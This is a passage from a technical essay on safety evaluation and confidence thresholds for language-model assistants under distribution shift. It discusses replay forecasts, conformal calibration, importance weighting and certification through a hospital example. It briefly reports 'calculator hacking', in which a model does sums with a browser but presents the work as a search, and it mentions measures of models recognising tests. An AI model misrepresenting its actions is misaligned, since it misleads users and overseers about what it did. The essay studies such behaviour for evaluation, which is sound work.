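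Williams and colleagues tried to remove both problems by replaying live conversations. They took random conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted the bad replies, and they used the resulting rate to forecast how often the new model would give bad replies in live use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

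The replayed conversations looked much more like real use. On all three measures of test recognition, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in live traffic.

When the live rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the hard prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts over all 20 categories were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Replay did better mainly where rates had changed substantially, and it had the smaller error in 8 of 11 such categories.

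Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations as well as on its predecessor's. The change in prompts between the two sets of conversations put forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. The largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live one, including how tools behaved.

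They then replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, all about two years old or older. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Old prompts from a different group of users thus gave a rough estimate of how often a general assistant misbehaves, which suggests that the lopsided LENS results are a poor guide to such assistants. The WildChat forecasts were less reliable for choosing between models, identifying the better of two only 63.9 per cent of the time.

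Replay is harder when the model acts on files and websites, because an unreleased model cannot safely repeat those actions on live systems. For its own staff's coding tasks, OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' responses. A judging model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated session 50 per cent of the time. It did so 11.6 per cent of the time at first, and 49.5 per cent once the simulator had the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use.

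Other researchers start from invented scenarios and make them more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), an automated auditor drafts several versions of its next message, and a model selects the one that looks most like real use. This method can cover dangerous situations that are missing from the logs, but the designer still chooses what share of the scenarios they make up.

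Realistic prompts are also hard to label. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who described how hard it is to get raters to agree on what counts as unsafe. The paper recommends integrating benchmarks with the settings where systems are used.

Before replacing its assistant, the hospital could replay its own logged conversations with the new model. It would have to check the method for itself, because OpenAI's study left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, which together make up most of the hospital's use. The log contains only staff conversations, so it can't show how the assistant would respond to patients, who have never used it. Before giving patients access, the hospital would need a supervised trial with a small group of them, chosen to include those who write briefly, in a second language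 or with several documents attached.

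## When a threshold set in one setting fails in another

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers when its confidence is above a cut-off and abstains otherwise. An operator who keeps that cut-off after the setting changes relies on an argument that is rarely explicit:

1. On the calibration data, at most 10 per cent of the answers above the cut-off were wrong.
2. In the deployment setting, confidence relates to errors in the same way.
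3. So at most 10 per cent of the answers above the cut-off will be wrong there too.

Step 2 most naturally means that answers with a given confidence are wrong as often as before, which is not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose half of the accepted calibration answers had very high confidence and an error rate of 2 per cent, while the other half had moderate confidence and an error rate of 18 per cent. The overall error rate was then 10 per cent. If 80 per cent of the accepted answers in the new setting have moderate confidence, the overall error rate rises to 14.8 per cent, although neither group has become less reliable.

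Step 2 is also a stronger premise than the operator needs. If the two rates changed to 6 and 14 per cent, with half the answers in each group, confidence would relate to errors differently, but the overall error rate would still be 10 per cent. Errors could even double among the answers the assistant withholds, and nobody would be affected. It is enough that errors among the accepted answers are no more common than in the calibration setting.

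The hospital can check this weaker premise by labelling a random sample of accepted answers. To find out whether the cut-off is stricter than necessary, it must also label some answers the assistant withheld.

A threshold reused in a new setting can be unsafe, needlessly strict, or adequate. An unsafe threshold lets through more errors than the target allows. A needlessly strict one meets the target but withholds answers that a threshold set for the new setting would release.

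### Changing only the prompt

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested whether thresholds transfer between settings, using three small open models and a target of 10 per cent. In one experiment, they set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, then changed the prompt template. The "formal" template used academic phrasing, and the "reasoning" template asked for explicit steps.

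| Template | Error rate, old threshold (per cent) | Answer rate, old threshold (per cent) | Error rate, recalibrated (per cent) | Answer rate, recalibrated (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3 | 86.9 | 7.3 | 86.9 |
| Formal | 7.8 | 90.0 | 7.8 | 90.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.3 | 67.4 | 6.7 | 36.0 |

The old threshold was adequate for the formal template, but with the reasoning template the error rate was twice the target. Recalibration brought errors back under the target, but the model then answered only about half as many questions. The questions and their right answers were the same throughout, so an operator can make a threshold unsafe just by editing the instructions.

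Salem and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its probability more widely when it reasons, which lowers its confidence even in right answers. This would explain why the old threshold accepted fewer answers, but not why more of the accepted answers were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the threshold let through about 63 wrong answers with the default template and 137 with the reasoning template. A general drop in confidence alone would have reduced that number. The model must have given high confidence to many more wrong answers, either because it made more mistakes or because its confidence had become a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

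### Strict thresholds and missing ones

In another experiment, Salem and colleagues set thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, and used them on ARC. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8 per cent of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5 per cent with a threshold set on ARC itself. The MMLU-Pro threshold was therefore much stricter than necessary for ARC.

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no questions on ARC. Salem and colleagues attribute this to an overly conservative threshold, but their discussion of limitations points to a different cause. Both models were wrong on more than 56 per cent of MMLU-Pro, so the method found no usable threshold there to transfer to ARC.

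Thresholds set on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, also led the models to answer none of the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Salem and colleagues conclude that the two datasets' score distributions and error rates differ too much for the thresholds to transfer. But the models still answered nothing when the thresholds were set on as many as 500 labelled TriviaQA questions. The result is therefore not evidence about transfer, because calibration failed even without a change of dataset.

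The same explanation fits an experiment on difficulty by Salem and colleagues. The model answered every easy question, with an error rate of 0.8 per cent, when the threshold was set on easy questions, but answered none of them when it was set on hard ones. The method must have found no acceptable cut-off on the hard questions, rather than a very strict one. Salem and colleagues had defined hard questions as those on which the model was least confident, so any cut-off taken from their confidence values would have let every easy question through.

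The test was repeated with difficulty defined by a different model's confidence. With a threshold set on easy questions, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 23.3 per cent on hard ones, which is unsafe.

If an assistant suddenly abstains on everything, its operator should check whether the threshold is too strict for the new setting or whether no threshold can meet the target there. If the threshold is too strict, the operator can reset it using newly labeled examples from that setting. If no threshold meets the target, the operator needs a better model, a better confidence score or a looser target.

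New labels worked well for Llama on ARC. The table shows the percentage of ARC questions Llama answered for each number of labelled ARC questions in the calibration data.

| Calibration data | 0 labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC only | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 55.9 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| MMLU-Pro and ARC | 28.8 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 |

Twenty-five labels are too few to set any threshold. A model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has a 7 per cent chance of getting all 25 questions right, and the method allows only 5 per cent. The method therefore needs at least 29 accepted answers without an error. Adding the old data let Llama answer more questions when there were 50 new labels or fewer, but reduced the number it could answer when there were 100 or more. The old questions were harder than the new ones here, so including them made the threshold stricter.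 If they had been easier, including them could have made the threshold unsafe.

Labelling errors can also make a threshold too strict. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5 per cent of the calibration labels, Qwen's answer rate on ARC fell from 84.9 to 56.6 per cent. When they flipped 10 per cent, it fell to 8.5 per cent. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, even a perfect set of answers would appear to contain 10 per cent errors.

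### When the target is out of reach

Some error targets cannot be met at a useful answer rate, whatever threshold the operator picks. As explained under selective prediction, an assistant with an overall error rate *m* must abstain on at least (*m* − alpha)/(1 − alpha) of all questions to meet a target error rate alpha. With a target of 10 per cent, it must abstain on at least 33 per cent of questions if its overall error rate is 40 per cent, and on at least 82 per cent if its overall error rate is 84 per cent.

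Kotte derives a sharper version for losses that vary by degree. Let M be the largest loss that any output can have, and *p* the share of outputs that the system releases. The released outputs have an average loss of at most alpha, and the withheld ones have an average loss of at most M. The overall average loss, *m*, is therefore at most alpha × *p* + M × (1 − *p*), and rearranging gives

abstention rate ≥ (*m* − alpha)/(M − alpha).

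Suppose that, on average, 30 per cent of the statements in a summary are unsupported, and that no summary exceeds 50 per cent. The hospital must withhold at least half of the summaries to bring the average among the rest down to 10 per cent. The simpler formula gives a minimum of only 22 per cent withheld, because it allows for summaries with no supported statements.

Kotte then applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 combinations of model and dataset, again with a target of 10 per cent. Two of the three transfers involved extracting names from text. For these, the table treats the loss, one minus the F1 score, as an error rate.

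| Transfer | Overall error rate after transfer (per cent) | Minimum abstention (per cent) | Target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports to social media posts (names) | 40–53 | 33–48 | 5 of 6 |
| News reports to Wikipedia (names) | 43–63 | 37–59 | 5 of 6 |
| TriviaQA to Natural Questions (answers) | 75–84 | 72–82 | 4 of 4 |

In the 14 failed runs, the error rate among released outputs ranged from 19 to 100 per cent. The two runs that met the target released no outputs or almost none.

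Many of the 14 thresholds that failed when the data changed may never have met the 10 per cent target, even on the calibration datasets. The Qwen models, which account for 11 of the 16 runs, had average error rates of between 24 and 55 per cent on those datasets, and Kotte lists no certified 10 per cent threshold for them there. The experiment is better evidence that the target was unrealistic for these models than that changing the dataset caused the failures.

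The minimum is much lower for a more accurate model. GPT-5.4, which was wrong on 16.4 per cent of the formal questions discussed earlier, would have to skip at least 7 per cent of them to reach a 10 per cent error target. That minimum assumes its confidence ranks right and wrong answers perfectly, but on those questions it ranked them little better than chance. Kotte calls the extra abstention caused by imperfect ranking the "ordering gap". A better confidence score can shrink this gap but cannot lower the minimum.

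Before reusing a threshold, the hospital can label a random sample of outputs from the new setting, including those the assistant would withhold, and calculate the minimum. With 1,000 labels, Kotte's formula subtracts about 4 points from the estimate to allow for sampling error. If the result is still 60 per cent, there is little point in adjusting the threshold.

### Thresholds that carried over

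Two studies had better results. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used language models as judges to compare two chatbot replies and predict which one people would prefer. If the first judge isn't confident enough, a stronger one takes over, and if no judge is confident enough, the system abstains. The operator chooses a target for agreement with people, which the method should meet in at least 90 per cent of runs.

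Jung and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on replies from some chatbots and tested them on replies from others. They repeated this 1,000 times.

| Target agreement (per cent) | Average agreement (per cent) | Answer rate (per cent) | Runs that met the target (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 73.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 75 | 75.3 | 91.4 | 92.5 |
| 80 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 90.8 |
| 85 | 85.2 | 55.4 | 91.0 |
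| 90 | 90.1 | 31.8 | 90.7 |

The thresholds worked at every level, but the system judged fewer pairs when the two sets did not contain the same chatbots. With an 85 per cent target, it judged 55.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 63.2 per cent when the chatbots were the same.

For targets of 75 per cent and above, average agreement was less than one point above the target, yet more than 90 per cent of runs met it. This is puzzling because agreement usually varies by more than that from run to run when thresholds are set on 500 examples, so a method that meets its target this often should overshoot by two or three points on average.

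The shift was also mild. The unfamiliar chatbots came from the same collection as the familiar ones, and the kind of conversation and the judges stayed the same. A hospital that replaces its assistant but keeps its reviewing model faces a similar shift, whereas moving from staff questions to patients' questions would change the kind of conversation.

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) describe a system that splits long factual texts into individual claims and makes the uncertain ones vaguer, for example by replacing an exact date of birth with the year. To set the confidence threshold, they find the lowest cut-off at which the system's replacement is true for each calibration claim, then take the 1 − alpha quantile of these cut-offs, as in split conformal prediction.

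Goren and colleagues set thresholds on LongFact, which has questions on 38 subjects, and applied them to FactScore, which asks for biographies. They report that the share of false claims stayed "broadly aligned" with the targets, most closely when the targets were low, though the results were worse than on LongFact.

The published result is an average over five models, which weakens its support for reusing a threshold. By the paper's summary measure of error, biographies were harder than LongFact questions for the four open models but not clearly so for GPT-5.2. If one model's threshold is too loose and another's is too strict, the errors can offset each other and leave the average close to the target.

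Unlike the hospital's question-answering assistant, the system can also replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one, and it can nearly always find one that is true. This makes low error rates easier to reach, but it can leave little information in the text. In ten biographies by gpt-oss-20b, a cut-off of 80 per cent confidence removed 64 per cent of the information, and 64 per cent of the remaining claims were still false.

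### What separates the cases

The error rate among accepted answers depends on three quantities: the overall error rate *m*, the share of wrong answers that the threshold accepts, *w*, and the share of right answers that it accepts, *r*. It equals

*m* × *w* / (*m* × *w* + (1 − *m*) × *r*).

Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of its answers wrong, and a confidence threshold accepts 30 per cent of the wrong answers and 90 per cent of the right ones. Then 7.7 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model's overall error rate rises to 30 per cent and the threshold still accepts the same shares of wrong and right answers, 12.5 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. At an overall error rate of 50 per cent, the figure is 25 per cent. An increase in overall errors can therefore make a threshold unsafe even if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

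In Jung and colleagues' test, there was little reason for any of the three quantities to change much. GPT-4, the strongest judge, disagreed with people on about 22 per cent of pairs when it judged all of them. To meet even the 90 per cent target, a judge with that error rate would have to skip at least 13 per cent of pairs. The system skipped 68 per cent, so the target was well within reach. In Kotte's transfers, *m* was far above the target. With the reasoning template, the number of wrong answers that passed the threshold more than doubled, so *m* or *w* must have risen.

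Whether a threshold still works after a shift also depends on its slack, the gap between the average error rate and the target. Without any shift, Salem and colleagues' thresholds gave Qwen3-4B an average error rate of 7.0 per cent, 3 points below the target. Salem and colleagues then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. This modest change used up nearly all the slack, raising the average error rate to 9.9 per cent. The observed rate exceeded 10 per cent in 47 per cent of trials, up from 11 per cent without the shift. Some of the violations in both cases are due to chance in the test samples.

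A stricter threshold can keep errors low despite such a change. When Salem and colleagues used a single threshold at which the model answered only 35 per cent of the shifted questions, the error rate in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10 per cent in just 1 per cent of trials. At that threshold, the hospital's staff would have to answer almost two thirds of the questions themselves.

None of these studies varies overall accuracy, the quality of the confidence score and the amount of slack separately, so this explanation is an inference from a few cases. It implies that the similarity of two datasets is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether a threshold will transfer. The threshold failed under the reasoning template even though the questions were identical, yet it roughly held in the move from mixed subjects to biographies. The pairwise MMLU results showed that differences in difficulty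 can also make a threshold fail between two subjects of the same benchmark.

### Transferring confidence estimates

An operator, such as a hospital, may want to keep the whole rule that turns a model's raw scores into confidence, rather than only the threshold. If the confidence stayed accurate in every setting, the operator could choose a threshold for each one without new labels.

Kamath, Jia and Liang studied an early version of this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They took a model trained on one question-answering dataset and tested it on mixtures of that dataset and five others. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. They then trained a second, small model to predict the first one's errors, including examples from a dataset that was not in the test. This let the system answer 56 per cent of the questions at 80 per cent accuracy,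 compared with 48 per cent when it relied on the first model's probabilities.

More recent work tries to do without labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) have a model answer each calibration question twice and record whether the answers agree. They fit a rule that converts a raw score into the expected rate of agreement, assuming that a model is more likely to be right when it keeps giving the same answer. After calibration, the model answers each question only once.

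They applied the rule to two kinds of raw score. One was the probability the model gave to the words of its response, and the other was a learned score, which a small classifier computes from the model's internal activations. The table gives the expected calibration error when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset and from different ones.

| Confidence estimate | Maths, same dataset | Maths, different dataset | Question answering, same dataset | Question answering, different dataset |
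|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw word probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated word probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Recalibrated learned score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

When the dataset changed, recalibrated word probabilities lost much of their advantage, and in mathematics they became worse than the raw ones. The recalibration rule was fitted to the relation between word probability and agreement on one dataset, and that relation was different on the other. The learned score lost only about half as much. Both methods still improved on raw probabilities when only the language of the mathematics problems changed.

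The last row barely changes because that system uses no calibration data. It estimates its confidence separately for each question from 100 sampled answers, which takes too much computation for most uses. It also fails when a model repeats the same mistake across samples, which may be why its error is higher on factual questions than in mathematics.

Recalibration of this kind, like temperature scaling, never reverses the order of two answers, so a hospital that wants fewer errors at the same answer rate still needs a score that ranks answers better.

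In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested confidence and thresholds on small models that choose from a fixed list of options. Their ten shifted test sets included new subjects, different class proportions, requests that none of the options covered, and lists with reordered or missing options. Fine-tuning and temperature scaling together reduced calibration error on these sets from 0.289 to 0.087. Because fine-tuning changed the model itself, this doesn't show that a temperature fitted in one setting works in another. The guard models discussed earlier gained little from a transferred temperature.

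Saeed and colleagues trained a score to predict errors from several signals, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. Like Kamath and colleagues, they included examples from other datasets, using two that did not appear in the tests. With a 10 per cent target, thresholds on this score let through too many errors in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. Thresholds set by the same procedure on the model's highest option probability did so in 5 to 15. Even without a shift, the method allows 10 per cent of tests to fail, or about 3 in 27, so the learned score came fairly close to its nominal reliability. But the 27 tests are not independent, since they repeat the same test sets with different random seeds.

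Saeed and colleagues deliberately did not use a prompt's distance from the calibration data in the score. In an earlier design, training led the score to rate distant prompts as likely to be answered wrongly. This was true of some shifts but not others. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, and the model confidently gave wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled the calibration data.

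They also state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not represent. For example, in one test set they removed the right option from every list, so every answer was wrong and the minimum abstention rate was 100 per cent. The hospital could run the same test by asking its assistant to choose from a list of unsuitable drugs.

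## Reweighting old calibration data

The most reliable way to fix a threshold that fails in a new setting is to label examples from that setting. Importance weighting instead reuses the old labels, weighting each example by how common its type is in deployment relative to the calibration data. If questions about children made up 10 per cent of the calibration data but make up 20 per cent of the prompts in deployment, each labelled question about children counts twice.

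The weight of a prompt x is its density ratio,

r(x) = (probability of x in the deployment setting) / (probability of x in the calibration setting).

Suppose the hospital has 900 labelled examples on topic A and 100 on topic B, but in deployment 10 per cent of prompts are about A and 90 per cent are about B. Each A example gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and each B example gets 0.9/0.1, or 9.

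Weighting can change whether a threshold appears to meet its target. Suppose that 45 of the A examples and 30 of the B examples have risk scores above 0.6. Without weights, 7.5 per cent of the scores exceed 0.6, so this threshold seems to meet a 10 per cent target. With weights, the scores above 0.6 account for 45 × 0.11 + 30 × 9, or about 275, of a total weight of 1,000. The expected violation rate at the hospital is therefore 27.5 per cent.

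### The weighted quantile

To set a new threshold, the hospital sorts the old risk scores from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until the sum reaches a fraction 1 − alpha of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new prompt, whose score the method treats as infinite because it is unknown.

For a new prompt on topic B, the weights add up to 1,009. With alpha = 0.1, the total weight above the threshold can be at most 100.9. The new prompt accounts for 9 of this, and each B example above the threshold adds another 9, so at most ten of the 100 B examples can be above the threshold. If all the weights were 1, the procedure would be ordinary split conformal prediction.

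Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, who proposed this method in 2019, showed that it keeps the usual coverage guarantee under three premises:

1. The change is a covariate shift.
2. Every kind of prompt in the deployment setting also occurs in the calibration setting (overlap).
3. The weights are correct.

### How much information remains

Weighting makes a few examples do most of the work. The effective sample size measures the loss:

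(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.11² + 100 × 9²) ≈ 123.

After reweighting, the 1,000 old examples are about as informative as 123 equally weighted ones, so the standard error of an estimated 10 per cent violation rate grows from 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

The hospital could get the same precision by labelling about 123 random prompts from the new setting, without relying on any of the three premises. Reweighting saves more labelling when the shift is mild. If topic B had grown to only 30 per cent of prompts, the effective sample size would be 692.

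### Estimating weights from text

The density ratios for real prompts are unknown, but an operator can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, which requires no risk labels. If the hospital trains the classifier on 1,000 old and 1,000 new prompts, 100 of the old ones and 900 of the new ones will be on topic B. The classifier should therefore give a B prompt a 90 per cent chance of being new, and the odds, 0.9/0.1, give the weight of 9. A small error in the probability can change the weight a lot. An estimate of 95 per cent would give a weight of 19.

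A classifier that separates old prompts from new ones too well gives the old prompts weights close to 0 and the new prompt a very large weight. Because the new prompt's weight is attached to an infinite score, the cutoff becomes infinite and the system has to keep every answer option.

Lin and colleagues designed domain-shift-aware conformal prediction to avoid this. They train the classifier on embeddings of the prompts, which have only 384 numbers each. The weights can still be extreme, so they also regularise them by replacing the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration example. This limits the influence of the infinite score and gives a single threshold for a batch of new prompts.

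If *n*ₑ is the effective sample size, the infinite score's share of the total weight then lies between 1/(*n*ₑ + 1) and 1/(√*n*ₑ + 1). With alpha = 0.1, the threshold is always finite if *n*ₑ is at least 81 and infinite if it is below 9. In the hospital example, the share is 9/1,009, or 0.9 per cent.

The regularised method no longer has the exact 90 per cent guarantee. Under the similarity assumption described earlier, where L limits how fast risk can change with the distance between embeddings, coverage is at least

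1 − alpha − 2 × L × (average weighted distance between the old prompts and the new one).

With L = 0.5 and an average distance of 0.2, the bound guarantees only 70 per cent. The operator cannot calculate it without knowing L.

### How much coverage the weights recover

Lin and colleagues tested the method on the 272 pairs of MMLU subjects where an unweighted threshold often fell short. For all 16 models, median coverage was higher with weights than without, and far fewer pairs had coverage well below 90 per cent. They present the results in charts and don't give an average gain in percentage points. With weights, the system also kept more answer options per question, an increase they call modest. Using other embedding models or classifiers made little difference.

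They argue that the weights do more than enlarge every set of options, because coverage rose most where it had been lowest and hardly changed where it was already adequate. But a uniformly more cautious threshold would produce a similar pattern, since a pair with 97 per cent coverage can gain at most 3 points, while a pair with 70 per cent can gain up to 30. Their own tests show that caution affects coverage. Multiplying the regularising weight by 2 or 5 made the sets grow quickly and raised coverage slightly, while with a smaller weight some pairs with large shifts could fall short again. A fairer comparison would use an unweighted threshold that gives the same average number of options.

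The experiment is also hard for any weighting method because all the calibration questions come from one subject and all the test questions from another, so the two sets overlap little. The classifier can only give more weight to the physics questions that look most like law questions, and these may not predict risk on law questions well.

### Updating the weights as prompts change

Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction needs a batch of new prompts before it can set a threshold. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead re-estimates the density ratio after every prompt. It splits a model's response into claims and removes those with a confidence score below a threshold. The target violation rate, meaning the share of responses that still contain at least one false claim, is 10 per cent.

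CoFact runs several estimators of the density ratio at once. Each restarts after a fixed number of prompts (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so some use only the latest prompts and others use a longer history. CoFact combines their estimates, giving more influence to the estimators that have performed well, and uses the result to reweight the calibration data. It receives no feedback on whether its answers to the new prompts were right.

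Hu and colleagues simulated shifts on medical answers and short biographies by varying the mix of test prompts in four patterns, including gradual change and random switching. The table gives the range of average results over the four patterns, each with 2,000 prompts.

| Method | Medical: coverage (per cent) | Medical: claims kept (per cent) | Biographies: coverage (per cent) | Biographies: claims kept (per cent) |
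|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unweighted threshold | 80.8–82.8 | 91.0–91.2 | 87.5–88.4 | 78.0–78.2 |
| Thresholds adapted to subgroups | 93.7–94.9 | 36.4–40.0 | 71.6–72.6 | 90.9–91.0 |
| CoFact | 89.4–90.0 | 71.4–71.8 | 89.5–89.7 | 74.8–74.9 |

CoFact came within a point of the target in every case. To do so on the medical answers, it removed about 20 per cent more of the claims than the unweighted threshold did. The simulation suits the method because the calibration and test prompts come from random halves of one dataset, so every kind of test prompt is likely to occur in the calibration data and the standard for a true claim stays the same.

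In a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues calibrated on the earlier half of the WildChat prompts and tested on the later half, in which the mix of topics had changed. The unweighted threshold and the subgroup method both missed the target most of the time. CoFact also fell short over the first 50 prompts and came close to the target only after about 150. So if the hospital suddenly opened its assistant to patients, the earliest patients would get the least protection.

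Hu and colleagues prove that the gap between the average violation rate and the target shrinks to zero as the numbers of prompts and calibration examples grow. One term in their bound is proportional to (V/T)^(2/3), where T is the number of prompts so far and V is the total change in the mix of prompts over that time. If the mix keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows as fast as T and this term does not shrink, so the guarantee becomes tight only if change slows down. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole period, so the violation rate can exceed the target for part of it.

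### A smaller medical test

Noh, Lee and colleagues (*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, 2026) also filter false claims out of medical answers. Their system, MACI, combines confidence scores from three language models and sets a separate threshold for each risk group. To create a shift, they ranked the answers by a score for how factual each one seemed, then put more of the easy cases in the calibration data and more of the hard ones in the test data. They estimated density ratios with a small classifier and resampled the calibration data to match the test data. The target in this table is 90 per cent coverage.

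| Risk of false claims | Coverage, original (per cent) | Coverage, resampled (per cent) | Claims kept, original (per cent) | Claims kept, resampled (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85 | 93 | 57 | 35 |
| Medium | 82 | 94 | 55 | 27 |
| High | 88 | 89 | 39 | 38 |

Resampling raised coverage in the low- and medium-risk groups, but overshot the target. The share of claims kept fell by half in the medium-risk group, although Noh and colleagues describe it as comparable. With an 80 per cent target, coverage in the high-risk group fell from 77 to 75 per cent.

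The classifier also benefited from inputs that summarized the same kind of factuality score Noh and colleagues had used to create the shift. A hospital would lack this advantage because, in live use, nobody tells the operator which variable has changed.

### Where the premises fail

Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift and may increase the error it causes. If topic B consists of questions about doses, and a new guideline has changed the right answers, reweighting gives the outdated labels nine times as much weight.

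Reweighting also cannot make up for kinds of prompt that are missing from the calibration data. Suppose 20 per cent of the new prompts concern a missing topic, and the violation rate on all the others is 10 per cent. The overall rate could be anything from 8 to 28 per cent, depending on the rate for the missing topic. A classifier that uses embeddings will still produce weights by favouring the nearest old prompts, which can make the data appear to cover the new topic.

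Even when the premises hold, large weights make guarantees looser. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) studies losses that can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter. The main part of its allowance for sampling error is proportional to the largest possible weight. With 10,000 calibration examples and 100 candidate thresholds, that part is 1.8 points without weights and 16 points if weights can reach 9. This is a worst-case figure, but an operator who wants a formal guarantee has to allow for it.

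Capping the weights reduces the variability and introduces bias. If the hospital capped the weight of B examples at 3, the effective sample size would rise from 123 to 176. But the reweighted data would represent a mix of 25 per cent A and 75 per cent B, and the estimated violation rate at the 0.6 threshold would be 23.8 per cent instead of 27.5 per cent.

### Promising both accuracy and answers

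A hospital may want to promise that at most 10 per cent of the assistant's answers are wrong and that it answers at least 60 per cent of questions. Without the minimum answer rate, the assistant could meet the error limit by declining to answer almost every question. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, August 2026) examines when an operator can certify both limits using labelled old examples and unlabelled new prompts. If the evidence is insufficient, the procedure must not issue a certificate.

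They prove that no procedure can always succeed if the operator knows only that the shift is a covariate shift and that no weight exceeds some limit of 2 or more. Their proof uses a maximum error rate of 50 per cent and a minimum answer rate of 50 per cent. However much data the operator has, there is some deployment where the assistant could safely answer 75 per cent of prompts, but any procedure that seldom issues false certificates refuses at least half the time.

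As a simplified case, suppose prompts come in millions of kinds. The assistant always answers half of the kinds correctly and the other half incorrectly, and neither the wording nor the model's confidence shows which half a prompt belongs to. In one deployment, the kinds it gets right become 1.5 times as common and the others half as common, so 25 per cent of answers are wrong. In another, the reverse happens, and 75 per cent are wrong. The risk of each kind stays the same, so both are covariate shifts, and their weights are small.

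If there are far more kinds than examples, hardly any kind appears in both the labelled data and the new log, so the operator cannot tell the two deployments apart. Any procedure that would issue a certificate in the good deployment would also issue one in the bad deployment. More data would eventually produce enough matches to distinguish them, but the same problem would arise for another pair of deployments with even more kinds.

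An operator therefore has to make an assumption about the weights. Liu and colleagues sort prompts into a fixed number of groups, chosen in advance, and assume that all prompts in a group have the same weight. The hospital might group prompts by department. If weights and risks vary together within a group, the certificates can be false, and the operator cannot detect this from the prompts alone.

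Certification under this assumption is possible but needs a lot of data. In 1,024 simulated settings, a procedure given the true weights issued certificates in 583, while one that had to estimate the weights issued them in 8. Neither issued a false certificate. In one setting, the procedure given the weights needed 16,384 examples to certify every time, and the one that estimated them needed 1,048,576. The two procedures also differed in other ways, so estimating the weights may not explain the whole gap. With about a million examples, the procedure that estimated the weights succeeded every time with four groups, 72 per cent of the time with eight, and never with 16.

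Standard weighted conformal prediction issued certificates in 40 of the settings, and in each of those settings far too many certificates were false. The method limits violations across all prompts, not errors among the answered prompts.

The usual effective sample size can also mislead an operator whose assistant declines to answer some prompts. In one family of 640 simulated cases, it had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of labelled examples the procedure needed. A similar measure based only on the answered prompts had a correlation of 0.94, though this fell to 0.50 in a second family. Suppose the hospital's assistant answers 800 of the A examples and 20 of the B examples. The effective sample size of those 820 answers is 44, compared with 123 for the full set.

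### A refusal on real questions

Liu and colleagues also tested their procedure on real data, calibrating on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and using NewsQA, a set about news articles, as the deployment setting. The targets were an error rate of at most 10 per cent and an answer rate of at least 60 per cent. The procedure refused in all 1,000 runs with each model, Llama-3-8B and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

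Labels from NewsQA later showed that the targets were probably out of reach. At a 10 per cent error rate, Llama could answer about 5 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek about 21 per cent. Even at a 20 per cent error rate, DeepSeek could answer only about 53 per cent. Better weights would not have helped. A simpler method that used the estimates without a safety margin issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9 per cent of runs, but the error rate in those runs was 27.8 per cent.

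The refusals were correct, but they are weak evidence that the procedure can detect an impossible target, because it also refused in almost all of the simulated settings, including hundreds where a certificate was possible with known weights. After such a refusal, a hospital would have to label some of the new prompts to find out whether its targets were impossible or its sample was too small.

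## Updating thresholds during use and detecting drift

Reweighting estimates the risk in a new setting from old labels. If the hospital keeps labelling outputs while the assistant is in use, it can instead adjust the threshold whenever it finds too many or too few violations. This works even under concept shift, because the new labels reflect the new risks.

### Adaptive conformal inference

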